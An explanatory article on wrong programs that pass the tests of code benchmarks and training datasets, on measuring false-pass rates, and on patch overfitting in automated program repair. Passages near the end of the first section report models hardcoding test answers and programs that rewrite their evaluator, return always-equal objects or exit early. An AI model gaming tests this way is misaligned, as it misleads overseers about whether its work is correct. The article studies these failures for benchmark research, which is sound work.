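# Incorrect programs that pass the unit tests of code datasets and benchmarks

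## What does it mean for a wrong program to pass its tests?

A code benchmark is a collection of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Each task pairs a description of the wanted behaviour with a set of tests. The model's program counts as a solution if it passes every test, and nobody reads it to check. Code datasets for training work in much the same way, and developers now use their tests to decide which programs a model should learn to produce more often. In both cases, researchers and developers treat a pass as proof that the program is correct, but a wrong program can pass if the tests are few and all miss the kind of input on which it fails.

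### Tests, suites and reference solutions

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In Python, it is often an assertion such as `assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3`, which raises an error if the two sides differ. A task's *test suite* is the set of tests that a program must pass, without exception, to be accepted. A *reference solution* is a program that the makers of a dataset know or assume to be correct. It shows that the task can be solved, and the makers often run it on new inputs to produce the expected outputs.

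*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) argues for testing a program by running it rather than comparing its text with a reference solution, because any task has a huge number of correct programs that look nothing like one another. BLEU, a score that measures textual overlap with a reference, was often higher for the model's wrong programs than for its correct ones. The paper also notes that human developers rely on tests when they decide whether to accept new code.

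Running a program on some inputs still leaves all the others unchecked. Suppose the task is to write a function `largest(xs)` that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model writes this:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The variable `best` holds the largest number so far and starts at 0. The function correctly returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [7] and 9 for [4, 9, 9], but for [-3, -1] it returns 0 instead of -1. It fails exactly when every number in the list is negative. However many tests there are, they expose the bug only if at least one of them uses such a list.

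A suite of *m* tests fixes the output at only *m* inputs, so infinitely many functions agree with the correct one on every tested input and differ from it on some other. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe input-output examples as an under-specification of a program's behaviour. They also warn that a high average number of tests per problem can hide problems with very few, and that several tests may examine similar cases.

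Tests are still useful, even though some wrong programs pass them. Models do not pick their programs at random from all the functions that fit the tests, and most wrong attempts fail on ordinary inputs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest problems, generated huge numbers of candidate programs per problem, and the one or two example tests in a typical problem statement eliminated about 99% of them.

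### Three ways for the verdict to mislead

A *false positive* is a wrong program that passes every test in the suite. The function above is a false positive if every test input is a list of positive numbers.

A *false negative* is a correct program that fails at least one test. Suppose the task's creator had used the flawed `largest` as the reference solution and recorded its outputs as the expected ones. The expected output for [-3, -1] would then be 0, and every correct program would fail. Reference solutions are sometimes wrong in practice. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to a well-known benchmark and also had to fix some of the benchmark's reference solutions. A correct program can also fail because a test requires something the description doesn't mention, for instance that `largest([])` return `None`.

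In the third case, the program is correct but too slow. Contest problems limit running time and memory. Suppose the lists may hold up to 200,000 numbers and the program has two seconds to run. A function that compares each number with every other one always finds the right answer, but it needs some 40 billion comparisons on the longest lists, while one pass through the list needs about 200,000. If the suite contains only short lists, the slow function passes. Li and colleagues call a program a *slow positive* if its outputs are correct but it would exceed the task's limits on large inputs.

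### Short functions

In the simplest benchmarks, the model writes one function of a few lines. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 Python problems. The model receives the function's name and arguments with a short description of what it should do, and writes the body. Tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then determine whether the function counts as correct. Chen and colleagues wrote every problem by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. Researchers still use the benchmark. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a strengthened version of the same 164 problems.

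MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is Google's counterpart. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 tasks from crowdworkers, who wrote a short description, a reference solution and three assertions for each. The standard prompt shows the model the same assertions that are used to test its program. Some descriptions were vague, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", so the team also checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand.

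### Competitive programming

In a programming contest, participants read a problem statement of several paragraphs, with the input and output formats and one or more example tests. They submit a complete program that reads input and prints an answer, and a server runs it on hidden tests under time and memory limits. Dataset builders collect old problems from websites such as Codeforces, which keep thousands of them. The hidden tests are harder to get. For example, Codeforces does not display a test in full if it is longer than roughly 400 characters, which tends to exclude the large inputs that would expose a slow program.

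APPS has 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis and similar sites, half for training and half for testing. Problems in the test half have 21.2 tests on average, but a few have only two. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that a wrong program can pass both tests by luck when the only possible outputs are YES and NO.

Li and colleagues built CodeContests to train and evaluate AlphaCode. It has 13,328 training problems and fewer than 300 for validation and testing, and it includes both correct and incorrect human submissions. To make up for missing tests, they altered existing inputs (for example, by changing an integer slightly or swapping characters in a string) and kept a new input only when 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also kept a validation or test problem only if it had at least five hidden or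 generated tests with at least two different outputs among them, so that a program that always prints YES could not pass. They did not apply this filter to the training problems.

TACO is larger, with 26,443 problems, about 70% of which come from APPS, CodeContests or both. Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write extra test inputs for it and ran 30 verified solutions to obtain the outputs. Their stated target was at least 200 tests per problem, but they report an average of 202.3 in the small test set and only 51.6 in the training set.

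### Repository tasks

In SWE-bench, a model must change a large existing program rather than write a small new one. The tasks come from GitHub, where users file *issues* (bug reports or feature requests) and developers respond with *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. After trial runs, 2,294 tasks remained. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change.

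The tests come from the developers' own pull request, which Jimenez and colleagues split in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path form the *test patch*. The rest is the *gold patch*, the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. The team then ran the test files twice, without the gold patch and with it, and sorted the tests by result:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They check that the issue is gone.
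- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times. They check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

A model's patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a half-finished fix therefore fails just as a patch that repairs the bug but breaks something else does. To guard against false negatives, Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the gold patch, since no one could guess the names.

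The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. So in a typical task only one test checks whether the issue is fixed, and the developers wrote it alongside their own solution, with no need to foresee how someone else's might be wrong. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the test patch touches, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, conclude that scores may be overstated for this reason even on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened. Later benchmarks cover other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

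### From verdicts to scores

A model can give a different program each time it tries a task, so researchers often report *pass@k*: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the suite. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* programs per task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the number *c* that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

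The fraction is the probability that *k* programs, picked at random from the *n*, all come from the *n − c* failures. One minus that is the probability that at least one passes, and the symbol in front averages this over all problems. If two of ten samples pass, pass@1 is 2/10. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs and 56 ways to choose five of the eight failures, so the result is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

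*c* is the number of programs that pass the tests, whether or not they are correct, and one false positive can raise pass@*k* substantially when *k* is large. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples and values of *k* up to 100. If all 200 of a model's programs for a task are wrong but one passes the tests, pass@100 for that task is 0.5.

### Tests as rewards

The same suites now help to train models, through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model samples several programs for a task, the tests return 1 for each program that passes and 0 for each that fails, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce programs like those that passed. This reward is only as reliable as the suite, although the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the reward "a clear and trustworthy signal". If every test of `largest` uses positive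 numbers, the flawed function earns the same 1 as a correct one. Zhang (2026) adds in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if a fixed suite accepts a wrong program, it does so every time the model produces that program, whereas random errors in the reward would tend to cancel out.

### Honest mistakes and exploits

One MBPP task that Austin and colleagues examined was to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. All the solutions they sampled from their best model removed every occurrence instead. These solutions still passed the three tests because no test string contained the character more than twice. For example, a correct program and the model's program both turn "hello" into "heo" when asked to remove "l". Given "hellolloll", however, a correct program returns "helollol" and the model's returns "heoo". This is a simple kind of false positive, an ordinary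 attempt at the task that happens to be wrong.

The other task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three assertions in the prompt used a Woodall number, 383, and the model's program returned true for 383 and false for everything else. It contains the answers to the tests but no method for recognising Woodall numbers. Austin and colleagues saw this only very occasionally. Other programs pass by interfering with the testing instead of attempting the task. Zhang lists several examples from experiments on models that learn to cheat, including programs that rewrite the code that evaluates them, return an object that compares equal to anything, or end the process early.

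Hiding the tests from the model makes it hard to copy their answers, and running them where the program cannot reach them prevents tampering. Neither measure would have stopped the program that deletes too many letters. A filter for tricks would also miss it, because it contains none. Only a careful reader, or a test with three copies of the same letter, would have caught it.

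## How is the rate of false passes measured?

To count false passes, researchers need a way to tell correct programs from wrong ones that does not depend on the test suite they are checking. They can read the programs, run many more tests, or use a contest website's verdicts. They then compare the results with the suite's verdicts. Published rates differ partly because some suites are worse than others, and partly because researchers divide by different totals and start from different collections of programs.

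### Four numbers that papers confuse

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 100 of them are correct. The tests accept all of the correct programs, but also 90 of the 900 wrong ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Seen this way, a test suite is a classifier that sorts programs into correct and wrong. *AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of problems from olympiads and university contests, rates test suites by the *true positive rate* (TPR) and the *true negative rate* (TNR):

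$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{accepted correct programs}}{\text{all correct programs}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{rejected wrong programs}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

In the example, the TPR is 100% and the TNR is 810/900, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. It equals 1 − TNR, so here it is 10%.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Dividing the same 90 wrong programs by the 190 accepted ones gives 47%. Several papers, including Li and colleagues' AlphaCode paper, call this the false positive rate. Readers who take 47% to be the share of wrong programs that pass will think that share is nearly five times what it is.

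Other papers report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program. This share depends heavily on how many wrong programs the researchers try per task, so a study that tries more will report a higher share even if the tests are identical. If each wrong program independently has a 1% chance of passing, at least one of 10 will pass about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 63% of the time.

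The last number is the drop in a model's score when researchers add tests. The model in the example scores 19% at first. If the new tests reject all 90 false positives and no correct programs, its score falls to 10%. The drop of 9 percentage points is the number of false positives divided by the number of attempts. Dividing the drop by the old score gives the FDR again (9/19, or 47%). In practice, the new tests also miss some wrong programs, which makes the drop too small, and they may reject some correct ones, which makes it too large.

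Any of these rates can depend on how it is averaged across tasks. Suppose one task has 900 wrong programs, of which 9 pass, and another has 100, of which 50 pass. Pooling all the programs gives an FPR of 5.9%, which mostly reflects the task with more programs, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 25.5%.

### Why the share of correct programs matters

The FDR depends on the tests and also on how many of the programs were correct to begin with. Let *p* be the share of correct programs in the pool. Correct programs that pass then make up *p* · TPR of the pool, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − *p*) · FPR. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted program is wrong is the second quantity divided by the sum of the two:

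$$\text{FDR} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 10%, every 1,000 programs divide up as follows:

| Share correct (*p*) | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows. But when almost every attempt is wrong, the small fraction of wrong programs that pass can outnumber the correct ones. Similarly, most positive results in screening for a rare disease can be false. A weak model on hard problems can therefore produce a very high FDR with tests that would give a much lower one for a strong model. For the same reason, an FDR measured with one model does not apply to another, and two datasets are hard to compare if the model found one of them much easier.

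The table uses the same FPR for every value of *p*, which is a simplification. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for the tests to catch.

### Where the wrong programs come from

A test suite's FPR depends on which wrong programs are used to measure it. In the earlier example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use only positive numbers. A program that always returns the first number fails any test where the largest number is elsewhere, while the program that starts its running maximum at 0 passes every test. The suite's FPR is therefore 0% on a collection of programs like the first and 100% on a collection of programs like the second.

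Contest websites are the largest source because they keep people's submissions together with the verdicts. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions per problem, 1.72 million in all, and calculated the TPR and TNR of each problem's tests. The paper attributes a low TPR mainly to faulty tests, such as those with an input that breaks the problem's own rules, and a low TNR mainly to tests that cover too little.

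Many rejected submissions contain mistakes that almost any test would find, so including them makes a suite look stronger than it is. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), up to 50 random inputs per problem caught 82.7% of a large pool of submissions that the contest website AtCoder had rejected. The same number of random inputs caught only 45% of 63 wrong programs that language models had written for recent Codeforces problems and that had already passed the example tests in the problem statement. The second pool is small, and the problems and websites differ, so the gap doesn't show how much the source of the programs matters by itself. But one would expect a lower rate for the second pool, since the example tests had already removed the easy failures.

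Codeforces also provides human-written programs that are almost correct. Contest participants can earn points by "hacking" a competitor's program, which means finding a valid input that makes it fail after it has passed the first round of tests. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems, but source code for only 2,196 of the hacked programs. These programs are harder for a test suite to reject than a random sample of failed submissions. Some hacks succeed because the program is too slow, so a hacked program that passes a suite may still produce correct outputs.

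Programs sampled from a model contain the mistakes the model really makes, but someone has to decide which programs are wrong. For their Codeforces test, Xie and colleagues started with 1,964 programs by several models, of which 596 compiled and passed the examples. They counted a program as wrong only if at least one of the test generators in their comparison produced an input that exposed it. They found 63 wrong programs this way, so at least 10.6% of the programs that passed the examples were wrong. The pool leaves out any wrong program that all the generators missed, which also makes every generator's catch rate look better than it is.

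Researchers can instead alter a reference solution, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, and check whether it still passes the tests. Some later work on SWE-bench counts the altered programs that pass. An altered program tends to be nearly correct, because most of its code is still right. But a model may seldom make the same mistake, and some alterations do not change what the program does. Researchers have to find and discard those alterations, or they will count correct programs as false passes.

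Finally, people can read a sample of accepted programs and judge each one. This measures the FDR directly and can reveal mistakes that no one has thought to test for. Researchers can't calculate the FPR this way unless they also know how many wrong programs the tests rejected. The method is slow, and the samples are usually small.

### Wrong programs among accepted contest submissions

If researchers use a website's verdicts as labels, they assume that the website's own tests are right. Two studies of AtCoder checked this.

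Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 solutions that AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. Extra tests exposed 3,440 bugs in total and found wrong solutions for 43.4% of the problems. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *TrickyBugs*, a dataset that grew out of the study. For each problem, the team wrote a small program that generated 100 random inputs within the limits in the problem statement. They set aside 48 problems that allow more than one correct answer, then ran all the accepted solutions to each remaining problem on the same inputs. They treated the most common output as correct and counted any program that gave a different output as wrong.

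Most of the programs can be wrong about the same input, so the level of agreement matters. More than 95% of the programs gave the same output on 89.7% of the bug-revealing inputs for C++, 83.1% for Java and 80.0% for Python. The researchers checked the remaining cases by hand. They later removed some C++ programs because of uninitialised variables, which can make a program behave differently between runs. The published dataset has 3,043 wrong programs for 324 of the original 939 problems, or about 35%.

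If each of the 3,440 bugs is a separate program, as in the later dataset, only 0.6% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The 43.4% figure is much larger because it is the share of problems with at least one wrong accepted solution, and the average problem had 577 accepted solutions. If the wrong programs had been spread at random, about 97% of the problems would have had at least one, so they were concentrated in fewer problems. Neither 0.6% nor 43.4% is an FPR, because the study did not include the submissions that AtCoder rejected.

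The true numbers are probably higher. The count of problems with a wrong solution stopped rising after about 15 inputs, but the count of wrong programs levelled off only around the 95th of 100. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that 100 inputs are generally enough for their method. However, only about five inputs came after that point, which is very few for confirming a plateau, and inputs drawn uniformly at random will rarely include a special case such as a list of identical numbers.

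AtCoder's tests were fairly thorough by the usual standards. The problems in the published dataset had an average of 28.2 original tests. *Who Judges the Judge* reports that the tests executed every line of 88.2% of the wrong programs and every branch of 78.9%. For 32.5%, the tests had a perfect mutation score, meaning they detected all the small artificial bugs that the researchers inserted into the program. These measures only show whether tests exercise the code that someone wrote, so they cannot reveal that the programmer forgot to write code for some case.

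In describing the 2023 study, Hort and Moonen give the share of problems as 43.1% rather than 43.4%, and they call the wrong submissions "false negatives" where the original abstract has "false positives". Both terms make sense because a "positive" is a detected bug for Hort and Moonen, who think of tests as a way to detect bugs, but a program accepted as correct for Liu and colleagues, who think of tests as a way to recognise correct programs.

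Xie and colleagues searched for wrong programs among 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They took the first 200 accepted submissions for each of 106 problems, or all of them if there were fewer. They gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent running GPT-5.4, the problem statement and one human solution, but not AtCoder's tests or the submissions under examination. The agent then wrote up to 50 inputs per problem that were likely to break wrong programs.

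The agent's tests and AtCoder's tests disagreed about 736 submissions. To find out which of these were really wrong, the researchers:

- ran each program again and dropped 7 whose failure they could not reproduce reliably;
- compared the expected outputs, which came from eight accepted human solutions, with those of a larger sample of submissions, and withdrew 125 accusations because the majority sided with the accused program;
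- removed 15 cases in which the outputs differed only by rounding;
- checked every input with a separate program, written from the problem statement alone, that rejects inputs the problem doesn't allow.

After this, 589 submissions remained, or 2.9% of the sample, across 74 of the 106 problems. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed; the researchers did not count programs that were merely too slow. As a last check, independently written new solutions to each problem confirmed the expected outputs for all the wrong answers, and a separate review identified the cause of each crash.

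The steps were necessary. Of the 125 withdrawn accusations, 123 came from a single problem, where the eight human solutions had misled the researchers. A majority of model-written programs can also be wrong. For 15 inputs to the Codeforces problems, more of them agreed on a wrong output than on the correct one. A majority is good evidence only if the programs do not share a mistake.

Four other agents, given the same task, found more wrong submissions, which raised the total to 906, or 4.4% of the sample. Xie and colleagues call this a lower bound. They had discarded another 1,094 submissions because the only inputs that made them fail were invalid, and they did not look for valid replacements. The rate is several times that of the 2023 study, but better tests explain only part of the difference. Xie and colleagues used early C++ submissions to problems of medium difficulty, while the older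 study covered three languages and many more problems. They don't claim that their rate holds for AtCoder as a whole.

Such errors distort the TPR and TNR of any suite graded against a website's verdicts. If 2.9% of the supposedly correct submissions are wrong, a perfect suite will reject them and receive a TPR of 97.1% instead of 100%. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports an average TPR of 89.35% and TNR of 90.30% for its tests on about 11 million solutions. Xie and colleagues object that its method takes the website's verdict as the truth. When a new test exposes a wrong program that the website accepted, the method treats the test as faulty and repairs it, so it may lose some tests that catch errors the website missed.

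*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives models the more direct task of finding errors in people's contest programs. Xie and colleagues note that these programs include submissions with a full score, and that each attack targets a single submission. Xie and colleagues' own agents wrote one set of inputs per problem and could reuse it for every submission.

### How much can a sample of fifty show?

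Manual inspection often covers only a few dozen programs, such as the 50 problems per dataset behind Li and colleagues' figures for AlphaCode. Suppose a reader finds that 30 of 50 accepted programs are wrong. The best estimate of the FDR is 60%, but another random sample of 50 could easily give 50% or 70%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions. For an observed share *q* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

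$$\frac{q + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Wrong programs found | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

The two intervals are far apart, so a sample of 50 is enough to distinguish a very bad suite from a fairly good one. The good suite's rate is still uncertain and could be anywhere from about one wrong program in 90 to one in seven or eight. The simpler textbook formula, *q* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the lower end of the interval for 2 of 50 below zero.

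The calculation assumes that the programs are sampled independently from the population of interest. Fifty programs for five tasks give a less precise estimate than fifty programs for fifty tasks, because programs for the same task often share a mistake and are checked by the same tests. The interval also does not account for mistakes by the person who reads the programs.

Finding no errors in a sample does not show that the error rate is zero. A person checked a random sample of 202 of the 906 submissions that Xie and colleagues' agents had flagged as wrong, and all 202 were wrong. With no errors, the upper end of the Wilson interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), so up to 1.87% of the accusations could still be false. *AetherCode* reports a TPR and TNR of 100% on the solutions its team collected, but it guarantees only a minimum of 20 wrong solutions per problem. If a problem's tests accept none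 of 20 wrong solutions, the interval for its FPR still reaches 16%. That figure is too optimistic, because the 67 experts who wrote the extra tests designed them to break those same wrong solutions. The team recognised that so few solutions might not be enough, and also had experienced problem-setters review the tests for every problem.

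## What did automated program repair find out about patches that only satisfy the tests?

Automated program repair is an older field than code-writing language models. A repair tool keeps changing a buggy program until some version passes the tests, whereas people in a programming contest try to solve the problem before finding out whether their program passes. The tests are the tool's only information about what the program should do. In 2015, researchers checked patches from the best-known tools and found that most were wrong. This was the first well-documented case of a search optimising against a test suite.

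### How GenProg looks for a patch

GenProg, one of the first of these tools, repairs programs written in C. Its input is the source code and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. GenProg then goes through four steps:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that a failing test reaches are suspicious, especially if no passing test reaches them.
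2. It creates a set of random patches. Each patch deletes suspicious code or inserts a copy of code from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg never writes new code, because its designers assumed that a program with a mistake in one place often has the right logic in another.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and calculates a score from the number that pass.
4. It favours the patches with higher scores, combines and alters them, and returns to step 3. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

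Researchers call this approach *generate and validate*. Two later tools differ mainly in how they search. RSRepair, first published as TrpAutoRepair, tries single random edits and drops a patch at the first failed test. AE searches without randomness.

On a benchmark of 105 bugs in large C programs, GenProg reportedly fixed 55 and AE 54, while RSRepair reportedly fixed all 24 that its developers tried.

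### Few of the reported repairs were correct

For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on published patches from three repair systems. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and separately checked whether it repaired the bug. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Of the 120 RSRepair patches they examined, 44 were plausible and 4 were correct. Of AE's 54 patches, 27 were plausible and 3 were correct. The share of plausible patches that were incorrect was therefore 95% for GenProg, 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE.

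Most of the patches had not passed the tests, but were counted as passing because of errors in the scripts that ran them. In libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. The script that runs PHP's tests is itself a PHP program, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the test script, and the set-up counted some of these crashes as passes. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible, meaning that they passed all the tests. All 304 of its implausible patches were for PHP or libtiff.

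Some of GenProg's random edits happened to disable the check, and the search kept them because they scored well. Nobody had designed GenProg to tamper with its tests, and it had no representation of what a test script was.

Although many of the plausible patches looked complicated, 104 of GenProg's 110 had the same effect as deleting a single piece of code or making a function return early. Typically, only the test that exposed the bug used the affected feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. The patches for a bug in gzip, a compression program, left the program unable to decompress non-empty files.

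To find out how much the more elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Its search space never exceeded 1,700 patches per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the other tools. It did at least as well as they had:

| Tool | Bugs tried | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
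|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Deleting code is occasionally the right fix. For two of the three bugs that Kali repaired correctly, the developers' fix also deleted an `if` statement. Even Kali's wrong patches were often in the place that needed work, and Qi and colleagues suggest using them to find it.

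They also tested whether better tests would help GenProg find better patches. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed every wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. The stronger suites removed the false positives but could not help GenProg find patches that it was unable to build or very unlikely to reach. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a patch's score did not improve as it got closer to a repair.

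### Patches and held-out tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed the idea of *overfitting* from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new examples. They treated the tests used for repair as training data and evaluated each patch on a second test suite withheld from the tool. *Patch overfitting* became the usual name for a repair that satisfies the given tests but not the intended behaviour.

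This required programs with two independent test suites, so Smith and colleagues assembled IntroClass from homework at the University of California, Davis. It has 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote the black-box suite from the assignment. The researchers created the white-box suite with KLEE, a program that generates test inputs, to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. Each suite has 6 to 10 tests per program.

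GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the 778 versions that failed some of the instructor's tests, and RSRepair for 57%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for RSRepair. A patch that fails even one valid test is wrong, so these percentages don't measure how many patches were correct. For programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

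The tools overfitted less when they had more of the instructor's tests, although the effect was not large. Where the tests came from mattered more. Patches built with the instructor's suite did much better on the generated suite than patches built with the generated suite did on the instructor's, even though the generated suite covered every branch of the reference solution.

One student's median function shows why. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using the generated suite, GenProg removed part of an earlier condition and inserted the equivalent of this line:

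```
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

The patched function passed all six generated tests. Only one of them, `med(2, 0, 1)`, has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. But for `med(6, 2, 8)`, the function now returned 8 instead of 6. The student's version had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

With a different random seed, GenProg made the function return the third number whenever no other case applied. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object to the student's equality checks, which the patch keeps, but if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Both patches passed the test suite, so only the random seed determined which one GenProg returned.

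Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches made no difference. Running several patches for the same bug and taking the most common answer helped slightly when RSRepair had used the generated tests, but not otherwise.

The students overfitted as well. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed some of the generated tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'.

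Other repair tools work out what a piece of code must return for the tests to pass, then construct an expression that returns it. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting in these tools too, on the IntroClass and Codeflaws datasets.

### Wrong patches are easier to find

If GenProg failed because it could not build the right patches, a tool with a wider range of edits ought to do better. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, tested this with two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on the same benchmark, leaving out 36 of its 105 "bugs" because they were really deliberate changes of functionality. Both tools make the same kinds of edits, but SPR tries them in an order set by hand-written rules, while Prophet has learned from past human patches which edits tend to be correct.

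Very few plausible patches were correct. Within 12 hours, Prophet's standard version found 2,564 plausible patches for programs other than PHP, of which 7 were correct. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute PHP's higher share of correct patches to its 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark has. That explanation fits the numbers, but PHP differs from the other programs in other ways too. Even with thousands of tests, over 90% of the plausible PHP patches were wrong.

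Long and Rinard then let the tools edit more places in the code and build more complicated conditions and expressions. Prophet's results for the bugs it could in principle repair were:

| | Standard search space | Largest search space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch found first | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong but plausible patch found first | 4 | 11 |
| No plausible patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

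The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet returned a correct patch for nine fewer bugs. In some of these cases, Prophet ran out of time. In the others, the tests were too weak to reject a wrong patch that Prophet reached before the correct one.

The order in which the tools tried patches also mattered. In the standard search space, SPR found a correct patch first for 11 of the 19 bugs, while Prophet did so for 15. Both tools used the same tests and had the same edits available, so Prophet's four additional repairs came from what it had learned about human patches.

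### Can tests or people judge patches better?

Much of the later work uses Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the developers' fixes. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes a trial of three repair tools on 224 of these bugs. The tools were Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, which repairs `if` conditions. According to Qi and colleagues, only 8 of the 42 plausible patches analysed in the trial were undoubtedly correct. A single researcher judged each patch. In other studies, the judges had often built one of the tools being compared.

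Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight tools, many of them for Defects4J bugs. Five developers compared each patch with the original fix. All five agreed on 118 patches, and the majority considered 152 wrong and 35 correct. The researchers who first labelled the same patches had called 45 correct.

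Le and colleagues also used two programs to generate new tests, with the developers' fixed code as the reference. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), these tests flagged 51 of the 189 patches, so they missed at least 101 of the 152 that the developers rejected. Le and colleagues concluded that generated tests were less reliable than the original researchers' labels but useful alongside them.

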